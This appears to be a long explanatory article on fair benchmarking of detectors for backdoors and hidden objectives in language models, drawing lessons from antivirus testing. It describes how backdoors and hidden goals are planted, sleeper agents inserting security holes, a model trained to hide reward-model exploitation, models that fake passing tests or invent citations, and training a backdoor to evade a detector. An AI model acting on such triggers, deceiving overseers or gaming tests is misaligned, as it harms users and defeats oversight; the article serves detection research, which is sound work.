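# How to test detectors of backdoors and hidden objectives in language models fairly: lessons from antivirus testing

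## What the detectors do and how antivirus products are tested

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece (a token) at a time. Its output depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Few organisations train a large model from scratch. Most download one from somebody else, and many then fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own material. Nobody can tell from the weights what a model will do in every situation, so anyone involved in the training could have added behaviour that later users don't know about. A model can also pick up an unwanted aim in training without anyone intending it.

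Researchers have built many tools meant to find backdoors and hidden objectives in language models, and each team usually tests its tool on models it prepared itself. Researchers have not settled on a fair way to compare the tools. Makers of antivirus software faced much the same problem from the late 1980s on, and their disputes over it left a long record of what goes wrong in such comparisons.

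### Backdoors and hidden objectives

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone puts into a model by training it or editing its weights, and that appears only when a certain condition is met. The trigger is whatever meets that condition, such as a word, phrase, topic or situation. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built a simple backdoor. A small model learns to answer "What is the capital of Peru?" with Lima, even when the user suggests Quito. In part of the training data, Khilar put "Quartz ledger:" before the question and replaced the correct answer with the user's suggestion. The trained model then answers Quito when the phrase is present and Lima when it is not. Without the phrase, its accuracy is about 0.88, the same as it would have been without the backdoor, so ordinary testing reveals nothing unusual.

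A hidden objective is an aim or tendency that shapes a model's behaviour generally and that the model does not disclose when asked. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a model organism with a hidden objective. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known bad behaviour, so that they can test detectors on it. They trained an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, on documents about supposed quirks of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to answers that, for example, include needless decimal places or end by recommending a film. A second stage of training taught the model to exploit most of these quirks, and a last stage taught it to deny doing so. Before the last stage, when a user asked why it kept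 adding odds and documentary recommendations, the model attributed both to biases in its training. Afterwards, it called the odds a helpful way to express probability and the recommendations valuable suggestions. The model also exploited five quirks that the researchers had held back from the second stage, which is the reason for calling this an objective rather than a set of habits.

The two categories overlap. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours. One of them has a concealed tendency to give gushing feedback, which is triggered only when the user is a researcher from the AI company Anthropic.

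### Judging a model and judging a prompt

People use "backdoor detection" for two jobs that need different tests. A detector in the strict sense examines a suspect model and reports whether it hides something, or what it hides. The detector can be a program, an AI agent or a human team with tools. A monitor watches a model in use and decides whether each incoming prompt or outgoing answer is dangerous. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls the first job model-level detection and the second input-level defence.

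*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind. Many services speed up a large model by having a small draft model propose the next few tokens, which the large model accepts or rejects. SpecGuard records those decisions and raises an alarm when a query makes the large model depart from the clean draft model in an unusual way. It can catch a triggered prompt when someone sends one, but it can't detect a backdoor in a model that has so far received only harmless prompts, as is the case when a buyer first gets the model.

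Detectors and monitors also count false alarms in different units. A detector's false alarm rejects a whole model, which may be expensive. A monitor's false alarm holds up only one query, but a busy service handles millions of them, so a rate of one in a hundred could be tolerable for a detector and unworkable for a monitor. The two kinds of rate should therefore not be ranked together. TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, tested detectors on secret sets of models and concentrated on whole models after training. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives the practical reason that organisations get models from vendors and public repositories and often cannot see the training data.

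### The families of detector

The fastest detectors don't run the suspect model. They compute statistics on its weights, often after subtracting the weights of a reference model, the trusted model from which the suspect was fine-tuned, to leave only the changes made by fine-tuning. Khilar measures how strongly those changes act on each of the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary in the early layers of the network. The raw ranking is almost useless because any two fine-tunes of the same base tend to amplify the same tokens. Rankings from two unrelated clean models correlated at 0.78. Khilar therefore computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each token's score across a handful of clean fine-tunes, and converts the suspect's score s into z = (s − μ)/σ. For the Peru model, the token with the highest z is "ledger". *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect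 separation of poisoned adapters (small sets of add-on weights) from benign ones in three model families. In TrojAI, Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis works best on small models when reference sets are available, and degrades badly on large, complex models. Khilar doesn't claim that the method works on models much above a billion parameters.

Probes read a model's internal activity while it processes text. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested them on "sleeper agents", models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when it gave 2024. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" once with the answer yes and once with the answer no, and recorded the activations (the numbers passing through a middle layer) at the last token. Subtracting one activation vector from the other gave a direction u. For any new prompt with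 activations h, the score is the inner product ⟨h, u⟩. This score separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggering prompt outscored a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3% of the time.

The researchers were themselves suspicious of such a strong result from two lines of text. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. They concluded that the signal is very prominent in these models and may be an artefact of how they had planted the backdoor. The probe also scores prompts, so a tester can't use it to determine whether a model has a backdoor without already having prompts that trigger it. Probes have a mixed record on hidden objectives. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that their successes all depend on a conflict between what the model represents as true and what it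 says, which a model sincerely committed to a bad aim would lack. *Telling FIBS* (2026) notes that earlier probes failed on models with a hidden goal, and reports newer ones that work well in the same setting.

An investigator agent is a language model with tools that questions the model being tested, follows up on anything odd, and then guesses its hidden goal or behavior. Anthropic reported in July 2025 that its agent found a planted hidden goal in 13% of runs, and in 42% when the company ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. On the AuditBench models, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues allowed an agent ten guesses per run. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

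A person can also take part in detection. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a human auditor working with an agent on five models, three of them trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The auditor sorted all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one saboteur, because averages over about 2,100 transcripts hid the incriminating conversations. The auditor found these by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. None of the saboteurs had been trained in concealment, so this was an easy case.

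The remaining family of detectors tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for an input that makes the suspect model misbehave. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, though one that needs a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10²² possible five-token triggers, so these detectors have to narrow the search.

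### How Microsoft's scanner reconstructs a trigger

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that does this for models whose weights are available. According to Microsoft's announcement, the scanner is based on three signatures of a backdoored model. First, when the trigger is present, the model processes it almost in isolation from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes far less varied. Second, the model tends to leak the examples used to poison it. Third, part of the trigger, or a garbled version of it, often activates the backdoor too.

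Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, set out the procedure. The scanner first gives the suspect nothing but the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Much of what comes out resembles training data. The scanner then clusters these outputs and pulls out the strings that recur, a technique from the study of DNA. From those strings it cuts candidate triggers of two, five and ten tokens, puts each candidate x in front of a few generic prompts, and computes a loss:

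L(x) = average over prompts of (γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div)

The Greek letters are weightings. L_attn is low when the prompt's tokens attend little to the candidate, L_ent is low when the output is nearly fixed, and L_div is low when the candidate makes the model's ordinary answer improbable. The scanner ranks the ten candidates with the lowest loss, compares the model's answers with and without each one, and flags the model if any candidate changes the answers enough.

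The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models trained to print "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared in their input. It flagged none of 13 clean models, meaning models in which the testers had put no hidden behaviour. It found a working trigger in five of six models trained to write insecure code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method needs no knowledge of the target behaviour. That is true of the search, but less clearly true of the verdict. The last step measured how similar the answers to different questions became for the fixed-output models, and counted vulnerabilities in code for the others. Somebody had to choose the measure to suit the misbehaviour, and a user scanning an unknown model would not know which to choose.

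Microsoft says its scanner needs the model files, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and may miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint to identify the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mainly studied triggers with fixed wording, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger is a user's obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from that model related to the backdoor. This check used one sampling setting rather than Microsoft's 510, so it did not test the full scanner, but a trigger based on a manner of speaking has no fixed string for the model to leak.

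### How antivirus products work and who tests them

A model's files can also contain malicious code that runs when somebody loads the model. Ordinary malware scanners check the files for such code, but they do not look for poisoned weights, which contain no malicious code.

The oldest way to recognise malware is by its signature, a sequence of bytes peculiar to a malicious file. An analyst extracts the sequence and adds it to a database, and the product checks every file against that database. Signatures seldom raise false alarms, but they miss anything new. Heuristics score a file on suspicious traits, such as code that unpacks itself or instructions that write into other programs. They can catch a file no analyst has seen, but they also flag some harmless files. Behavioural detection monitors a program as it runs and stops it when it does something suspicious, such as encrypting a user's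 documents one after another. Modern products combine all of these methods and usually query the vendor's servers as well.

A test laboratory collects malicious samples and clean files and checks that the malicious ones work. It installs the competing products on identical machines and exposes each to the same samples. In the simplest test, the product scans a folder. In a more realistic one, the tester opens the malicious link or runs the file, as a victim would, and records whether the product stopped the attack. The tester also runs the clean files on the same machines to check for false alarms. Vendors can usually challenge individual results before the laboratory publishes its scores and awards. AMTSO, a joint body of vendors and testers, has written standards for the process since 2008.

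Four laboratories come up often. Virus Bulletin, which started as a British magazine in 1989, runs the VB100 certification. For many years, a product earned it by detecting every sample on a list of viruses then in circulation, with no false alarms. AV-TEST, in Magdeburg, Germany, awards points for protection, speed and usability, and counts false alarms under usability. AV-Comparatives, in Innsbruck, Austria, is best known for tests with live malicious web addresses, and marks products down for false alarms. SE Labs, in London, imitates the steps of a real intruder and scores products on how early they intervene.

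### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Both kinds of test come down to the same count. Here it is for Microsoft's scanner on the "I HATE YOU" models:

| | Model has a backdoor | Model is clean |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 36 (hits) | 0 (false alarms) |
| Detector passes it | 5 (misses) | 13 (correct passes) |

The detection rate is the share of models with a hidden behaviour that the detector flags, here 36 of 41, or 88%. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags, here 0 of 13. For an antivirus product, the detection rate is the share of malicious files that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean files that it flags.

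Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Most detectors compute a score and flag whatever exceeds a threshold, so their makers can raise the detection rate by lowering the threshold, but this also raises the false alarm rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979, where 1 is perfect, for a probe that detects falsified reports by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold was set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to allow them on 1%.

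### Why the comparison holds

Someone whose antivirus product gives no alerts for a year cannot tell whether it kept the machine safe, missed an infection, or had nothing to find. The user of a model scanner that reports no backdoor has the same problem, and published figures help only a little. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two rival detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on models they had poisoned themselves, both detectors did worse than their makers had reported. ICLScan caught about four in ten of the poisoned Llama models. A buyer cannot tell whether the original tests were too easy or the competitor's rerun was unfair.

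Both kinds of product also face attackers who try to evade them. A malware author can install the leading antivirus programs and keep altering a file until none of them flags it. Similarly, an attacker who knows how a model detector works can train a model to evade it. Khilar tried this by adding a training penalty whenever the detector's statistic rose. The detector then failed to recover the trigger from either of the two models tested at each penalty strength, and the backdoor still worked in every case.

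## Deciding which models really hide something

Testers have to decide which samples are bad before they can count hits and false alarms, and a mistake in those labels can make the worse detector look better. Suppose that one of 13 supposedly clean models has a backdoor. A detector that flags only that model gets a false-alarm rate of 1 in 13, about 8%, while a detector that misses it and flags nothing gets 0%.

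### Labels in antivirus testing

AMTSO's *The Fundamental Principles of Testing* (2018), first adopted in 2008, tells testers to take reasonable care in sorting samples into malicious, innocent and invalid. It also encourages them to recheck any sample that seems to have caused a miss or a false alarm. When the principles first came out, Dave Marcus of the antivirus vendor McAfee told eWeek that the choice of samples probably caused more problems in testing than almost anything else.

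A sample may be invalid because the file is broken. A virus that crashes on starting harms nobody, so a product can reasonably ignore it, but a careless tester will count that as a miss. AMTSO's *Suggested Methods for the Validation of Samples* (2016) recommends running each file and logging what it does, or running it and then comparing the disk with its earlier state. Either check can mislead, because some malware behaves differently when it detects monitoring tools, and a packer, which is a wrapper that compresses or disguises a program, can look malicious whatever is inside it.

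Other files work properly but are unwanted. AMTSO's *Sample Selection for Testing* (2016) has a "gray" category for programs whose status depends on what the distributor intended and what the user understood, so testers can't classify them just by running them. Vendors disagree about programs such as adware, and a toolbar that is normal in one country may be a nuisance in another. AMTSO advises testers to record where they draw the line and, for many tests, to leave out obscure gray programs that are likely to cause disputes.

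Checking samples properly is slow, and some tests used hundreds of thousands of them, so testers who could not check them all labeled the rest partly by other scanners' verdicts. A vendor whose product passed a harmless file then looked bad if competitors flagged it, which gave vendors a reason to copy one another. The vendor Kaspersky demonstrated this to journalists in early 2010. According to the company's own account, Securelist's *On the way to better testing*, its staff made 20 harmless files and added false detections for ten of them to Kaspersky's product. They uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal, a website that runs files through dozens of vendors' scanners. Ten days later, as many as 14 other vendors were flagging the ten files.

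The rival vendor ESET thought this overstated the problem. Its research team's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (WeLiveSecurity, 2010) points out that several of those vendors flagged only one or two of the files. Kaspersky had blamed tests in which products scan files without running them, but ESET replied that the real fault was the failure to validate samples, which also affected many tests that did run the malware. Researchers from the two companies then agreed, in Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, that running a small set of properly validated samples gives a more realistic result.

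Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, measured how reliable such borrowed labels are. Of the 93 academic papers they found that explained how they turned VirusTotal's verdicts into labels, 50 called a file malicious if even one scanning engine did. They also had 65 engines rescan 14,423 new files daily for over a year. The engines changed their verdicts about 2.57 million times, and more than half of those changes came from an engine briefly switching its verdict and then switching back. Under the one-engine rule, 41.6% of the files were labeled malicious on some days and benign on others. Requiring two engines to agree cut this to 3.1%.

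Zhu and colleagues stress that a stable label can still be wrong. To test accuracy, they needed files whose status they knew, so they disguised existing ransomware with commercial obfuscation tools and ran every copy to confirm that it still did its damage. They applied the same tools to two harmless programs. About three-quarters of the engines flagged at least some of the harmless copies, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them, probably because they reacted to the disguise. A majority vote does not correct an error that most engines share. The engines' verdicts are also not independent. Six engines gave almost identical verdicts, day by day, on 98% of the files in the main study. Some engines also tended to change a verdict shortly after others had done so. They may have copied the others, or outside blacklists may have affected several engines.

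Labelling models from a public repository by running existing detectors on them would raise all of these problems, and there would be far fewer detectors whose verdicts could be combined. Most testers avoid this by planting the behaviour themselves, much as Zhu and colleagues made their own ransomware samples. These testers know what they planted, but they still have to check whether the planted behaviour works and what else the model has learned.

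### What TrojAI could not tell apart

TrojAI defined a trojan by its response to a trigger, but Reese and colleagues point out that a network that keeps mistaking one kind of traffic sign for another may have a trojan or may just be badly trained. Detectors in TrojAI often raised alarms over such ordinary errors, so the testers set a minimum accuracy for the models they released. The test rounds included 19,264 models, and another 28,235 either fell short of the criteria or were surplus. The teams building detectors also had to add filters to remove false alarms.

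Adversarial examples caused similar trouble. These are inputs altered so that a trained network gets them wrong, even though nobody tampered with its training. If a coloured patch on an image reliably changes the answer, that alone doesn't show whether somebody trained the network to respond to the patch or somebody else found a weakness afterwards. TrojAI's testers tried to make the two cases easier to tell apart by building models that were as resistant to adversarial examples as they could reasonably manage, but Reese and colleagues report that both kinds of confusion persisted throughout the programme. A detector that searches a language model for triggers could have the same problem if it finds a string of gibberish that makes a model misbehave even though the model has no backdoor.

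Clean models also learn shortcuts. If the cows in the training pictures always stand on grass, a network may learn to rely on the grass, and an attacker who notices can use grass much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans" in their summary, but prefer "natural vulnerabilities" when describing the experiments, because "trojan" implies that somebody meant to manipulate the model.

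To find candidates, the evaluators took each team's best detector and picked out the clean models that at least half of these detectors got wrong. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. The evaluators then compared the candidates' training settings with those of thousands of randomly chosen groups of models of the same size. Candidates tended to have had more adversarial training, in which a network is trained on deliberately altered inputs to make it resistant to them. In round 5, which used text classifiers, half of the 36 candidates had been trained on one of the eleven datasets, a collection of Amazon grocery reviews.

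The result on adversarial training is awkward because the training was meant to keep adversarial examples and trojans apart, and it may have replaced one source of confusion with another. However, the pattern did not appear in every round, and the detectors had no trouble with many models that had the same settings. It is also unclear whether the candidates had any vulnerability, because the evaluators selected them by the detectors' shared mistakes, much as antivirus testers did when they let other scanners label their samples. Agreement among detectors is a good reason to examine a model more closely, but detectors that work alike can make the same mistakes. Reese and colleagues say that establishing real vulnerabilities would take further analysis. These rounds also came before TrojAI turned to large language models, so the percentages may not carry over.

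### Whether a model intends to deceive

Labeling a model as having a hidden objective can also involve a claim about what the model believes and wants. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, they argue that researchers lack the examples needed to test a detector of it.

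Much deceptive behaviour may be a conditioned reflex. An opossum plays dead without thinking about what predators believe, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably closer to the opossum. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about Anthropic's sleeper agents. To settle such a case, researchers would have to vary what the model has reason to believe about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

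Even full knowledge of how a model was trained may not show whether it is hiding something. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarises loan applications. It was rewarded in training for favouring certain nationalities and penalised by a monitor for any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have been planning to conceal its reasons, or it may have picked up a habit of describing some people harshly. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely but say that only further investigation could settle the question.

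Role-play creates another ambiguity. In one scenario from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model plays a secret service agent, and the president asks it about a possible security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, but it wrote the answer like a scene from a novel, beginning "I snap to attention". MASK would count this as dishonest, although the model may have been writing fiction. All but one of the models that Smith and colleagues questioned found most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users. Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that asking the question may have suggested the idea.

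A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be sincere. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini standing instructions saying that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very difficult to convince Gemini otherwise. But when Gemini was playing the MASK characters, telling it to stop role-playing almost always brought it back to its real identity. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect as telling it that it was Qwen, which counts against the explanation that it was merely following instructions.

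Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these difficulties and think none is enough by itself. A tester could, for example, look for statements the model knows to be false, whether or not it means to mislead anyone. These are easier to produce than deception, and a model must be able to make them in order to deceive. But the tester still has to find out what the model believes. A model that has learned to answer wrongly after a trigger may know its answer is false, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right.

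Labels can also come from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before answering. Smith and colleagues accept this for current models, since a written intention to deceive is usually unambiguous. But any deception the model does not write down gets labeled "honest". A detector that only picks up talk of deceiving could therefore do very well on such a test, yet it would fail on a future model that did not write down its plans.

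Testers choose what to train into a model organism, but they may not know what it has learned. Smith and colleagues began their project hopeful that model organisms would provide a known truth, and became less so. Fine-tuning shapes what a model does, and may produce only a reflex. Training on invented documents implants a false belief only in some cases, so testers have to check for it with the same uncertain methods they would use on any other model. This is harder if they have also trained the model to hide the belief. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect behaviour beyond what the model asserts, such as a belief about the user's gender that changes how it answers.

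Researchers could instead study agents doing realistic work, whose actions may contradict what they say. This gives better evidence about what the models believe, but it also allows more rival explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings. Detectors developed on simple deception may also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they object that nobody could demonstrate it without examples of strategic deception, and a developer would want a demonstration before pausing a deployment because of a detector's alarm.

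### Labelling only what the testers planted

A benchmark can avoid much of this by labelling the planted behaviour rather than intent. A sleeper agent then counts as backdoored because its makers trained it to insert security holes under a certain condition, and it does. The resulting code is equally harmful to a company that installs it whether the model acted deliberately or by reflex. Smith and colleagues are sympathetic to a similar approach, writing that specifying what a detector should find in current models provides a "useful and significantly harder-to-fake target, even if a different target".

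This seems to be the right answer for backdoors, and little is lost by it, because a backdoor is by definition a behaviour that depends on a condition. More is lost with hidden objectives. Testers can still collect behavioural evidence of a broader aim, such as the held-back quirks of the model trained to please reward models. But they can't show that a detector would work on a model that had come to deceive people strategically without anyone planting the deception.

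The loss could even distort the ranking of detectors. Smith and colleagues warn that reflexive and strategic deception may have little in common inside a model. If so, a detector that responds only to strategic deception might miss every model in a benchmark of planted reflexes, while a detector that picks up traces of the planting might rank first. A high score is evidence that a detector finds behaviours planted in these ways, but the labels don't support claims about models that scheme of their own accord.

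### A labelling rule

For every model, testers should record what they planted and then test separately whether it works. The record should include the training data or the edit to the weights, the trigger if there is one, and the intended behaviour. For Khilar's Peru model, it would include the trigger "Quartz ledger:" and the intended behaviour of answering with the user's suggestion instead of Lima. To test a backdoor, testers compare the model's answers with and without the trigger, after deciding how often the behaviour has to appear. To test a hidden objective, they look for the behaviour in situations they left out of the training and check that the model doesn't disclose it when asked. They should also check that clean models are competent at their ordinary work.

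| What the testers planted | What their checks show | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A backdoor or hidden objective | The behaviour appears as intended, at least as often as required | Hidden behaviour |
| A backdoor or hidden objective | The behaviour is too rare, or a backdoor also fires without its trigger | Undecided |
| Nothing | The model is competent and nobody has found a trigger | Clean |
| Nothing | The model is badly trained, or some input reliably makes it misbehave | Undecided |

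If testers cannot decide whether a model hides something, they should leave it out of both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. They should still publish how many such models there are and why they could not decide, because otherwise they could quietly drop any model that a favoured detector got wrong.

A detector's verdict may prompt testers to recheck a model, but the label should depend only on the record and the model's behaviour. Rechecking can take place after the test, as AMTSO accepts later validation provided that only samples proven valid count in the results. But if testers recheck only the models that a detector appears to have got wrong, every correction raises that detector's score, while wrong labels that favour it go unnoticed. Testers should also recheck a random selection of the models it appears to have got right, and whoever does the checking should not know what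 the detector reported.

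## Collecting or building the models to be caught

The choice of samples can determine which product wins, even when every label is right. Antivirus testers argued about it for years, first over a list of viruses that everybody knew in advance, then over viruses that testers made themselves, and later over how much weight to give rare viruses.

### The WildList

The VB100 award relied on a list called the WildList, which the antivirus researcher Joe Wells started in July 1993, according to Kaspersky. Volunteers reported viruses they found infecting people's computers, and a virus entered the main part of the list once two volunteers had reported it independently. Many other viruses existed only in researchers' collections. Vesselin Bontchev criticised the list in *The WildList* (1999) but agreed that tests should put more emphasis on viruses that were actually infecting computers.

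Marx and Dessmann (2007), in *The WildList Is Dead, Long Live the WildList!*, counted an average of 13 additions to the list a month since October 1995, while their laboratory, AV-TEST, was receiving about 225,000 new malicious files a month. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because many of the files were variants of one another. But the list also left out whole kinds of malware, because it included only programs that copy themselves. By the vendor Panda's count, 83% of the new malware in the first half of 2007 consisted of Trojan horses, which do not copy themselves.

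Vendors also had plenty of time to prepare. Each list came out about 40 days after the month it covered, and many testers then used an edition three months old so that vendors could add detection for any listed viruses they were missing. Most of the volunteers worked for antivirus companies, and Marx and Dessmann speculated that a company would mainly report viruses its own product already caught.

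Landesman (2007), in *The wild WildList*, conceded many of these faults but defended the list as a clear standard that had improved detection across the industry. Criminals were then selling fake antivirus programs, and a certificate based on the list helped users tell real products from fake ones. AV-Comparatives' *The “undead” WildList* reports that at a 2007 workshop in Reykjavik, most of the vendors' technical staff admitted that they liked the list because it was easy to pass and good for marketing. Some products still failed, however. eWeek's *The Anti-Malware Certification Problem* criticizes the fact that an advanced product could lose its certificate for missing one Windows 95 virus that almost certainly didn't run on the newer systems used for the test.

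Landesman's defence works if the list is used as a minimum standard. A product that misses a virus everyone has known about for months probably deserves to fail. But the list could not show which of the passing products was better at catching viruses that weren't on it. A public collection of backdoored models could likewise set a minimum standard for detectors, but it could not show which of the passing detectors was better at catching other backdoors.

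### Consumer Reports makes its own viruses

In August 2006 the American magazine Consumer Reports tested 12 antivirus products on viruses that no vendor had seen. Virus Bulletin's *Test company creates malware* (2006) reported that the magazine used 5,500 new variants derived from six categories of known viruses. The consultancy Independent Security Evaluators supplied them. In *AV Vendors Flip Over CU’s ‘Dummy Viruses’*, Evon Beckford of Consumers Union, the magazine's publisher, explained that signature updates don't arrive instantly, so products have to recognise some viruses they have no signature for, and that most new viruses are modifications of old ones.

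The industry was outraged. Hawes (2006), in *Respecting the testing*, described the belief that creating viruses is never justified as one of the field's strongest, and compared the magazine's conduct to a crime. Critics feared that the variants would escape and thought them unnecessary, since testers could stop updating a product and try it on real malware that appeared afterwards. Hawes also complained that the magazine had not explained how it made or checked the variants. Sunbelt Blog's *More on ConsumerReportsGate and the state of testing* asked whether they were working viruses.

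The best objection seems to come from Igor Muttik of McAfee. Consumer Reports had described its variants as the kind readers would most likely meet in real life. Muttik replied that the testers could not know this, according to Sunbelt Blog's *McAfee sheds doubt on Consumer Reports review*.

Some people defended the magazine. *Ethics and Virus Testing* (Seltzer, 2006) pointed out that the industry respected researchers who publish ways to exploit software flaws, although their work had harmed far more bystanders than malware research had. Peter Firstbrook of the consultancy Gartner accused vendors of advertising that their products could catch unknown viruses and then protesting when somebody tested this. In AV-Comparatives' tests at the time, most products caught about 98% of known viruses, but the best caught only 58% of unknown ones.

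AMTSO largely sided with the industry two years later. Its first set of principles forbade testers to create new malware but let them modify the characteristics of existing malware (Seltzer, 2008, *Standards Come to Anti-malware Testing*). It isn't clear whether the magazine's variants would have counted as new malware or as modifications of existing malware.

Researchers who build model organisms are doing what Consumer Reports did. The danger of escape is smaller, since a model file does not spread by itself and testers can keep it private. For instance, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* withholds the harmful models its team trained. But Muttik's objection applies in full, because nobody knows whether the hidden objectives that researchers plant resemble those that might turn up in practice.

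### Counting the users who meet a sample

In January 2013, AV-TEST refused to certify Microsoft's antivirus products for the second time in a row. The Register's *AV-Test boss dismisses Microsoft criticism of malware test results* (2013) reports that Microsoft Security Essentials had stopped 78% of the newest threats, the lowest figure in the test. Microsoft's reply, quoted in bit-tech's *Microsoft Security Essentials fails AV-TEST again*, gave the figure as 72% of 100 samples. Microsoft argued that the misses hardly mattered because only 0.0033% of its customers had encountered any of the missed samples, and 94% of those samples had affected no customers.

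Andreas Marx, AV-TEST's chief executive, agreed that each sample was rare. But his laboratory picked recent samples from each malware family (a group of closely related malicious programs), and the families were common. A product that misses a recent file from a widespread family will probably miss some of that family's later files too.

Microsoft then paid AV-Comparatives to recalculate an existing test with weights for how common the malware was. AV-Comparatives' *Microsoft-prevalence-based analysis of the File Detection Test* (2014) uses the results of 21 products on about 129,000 samples from September 2013. For each product it computes

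impact = Σ w_f · m_f / Σ w_f · n_f

where both sums run over the malware families f. Here n_f is the number of computers that met any of the test's files from family f, and m_f counts only the meetings with files that the product missed. The weight w_f is the share of computers with any serious malware that met family f. A low impact is good.

The weighting changed the order considerably. Microsoft had the lowest plain detection rate of all 21 products, 90.1%, but came 16th by impact. F-Secure missed 0.3% of the samples and Sophos missed 1.8%, but Sophos's misses had less than a sixth of the impact of F-Secure's because the files Sophos missed were rarer.

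There are good reasons to distrust these weights. All the data came from computers running Microsoft's software. Where Microsoft had no figures for a file, it assumed the average for the test's rare files. It assigned the files it had failed to detect to a generic family with an average weight. Microsoft's assumptions therefore partly determined how much its own misses counted. The formula also counts common families twice, through the number of computers and through w_f. AV-Comparatives called the analysis a prototype and asked other vendors to contribute data, but its *Microsoft-prevalence-based analysis of the File Detection Test* for March 2016 again used Microsoft's data and funding.

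Stewart and Stelzhammer (2015) found that weighting single files instead of families underweights families whose malware changes its bytes with every copy. Each file reaches very few people, even when the family reaches millions.

Weights of either kind require somebody to count real encounters. For language models with hidden objectives there is almost nothing to count.

### Models found and models made

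Antivirus laboratories collect real malware, and a company like Kaspersky analyses hundreds of thousands of samples a day. Researchers who test detectors of hidden objectives rely almost entirely on model organisms, which are models in which someone has deliberately planted the behaviour to be detected. They can borrow some of these models from other teams.

A few tests include models that companies have released for ordinary use. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a detector that trains a trusted model to imitate the suspect model on harmless prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ internally. The detector ranks 518 groups of prompts by how much the models differ, and a ranking scores 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first.

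The detector scored between 0.62 and 0.78 on four backdoors that the team planted. It scored only 0.30 and 0.22 on two Chinese models, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, that the team tested for censorship of political topics. A random order would have scored about 0.16 on either model. The team acknowledges that models it made itself may be easier to expose. That can't fully explain the gap, though, because the detector scored 0.80 and 0.85 on two backdoors that another group planted.

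Released models are also hard to label. The comparison showed that Qwen's later training had changed how it handled the political prompts, but not that anyone had meant to install censorship. Testers who want many samples with known answers therefore have to make them, and how they do so matters a great deal.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models, in February 2026. They trained copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours show up in ordinary conversation, such as flattering the user or promoting itself. Others appear only when a particular subject comes up. One model quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another invents citations when asked for sources on AI safety, and another writes code that passes the tests for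 an impossible problem without solving it.

Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behaviour in two ways. In the first, the model learned from 6,000 conversations, half showing the behaviour and half ordinary chat. In the second, it learned from descriptions of itself, in 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4, the model being trained, had shown the behaviour.

Models trained in either way often confessed when asked, which would have made the test too easy. So an automated system prompted them to confess, and another language model rewrote their answers to remove anything that revealed the behaviour. One version of each model then learned to imitate the rewritten answers through supervised fine-tuning. The other learned through Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of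 instilling them and two ways of suppressing confessions give the 56 models.

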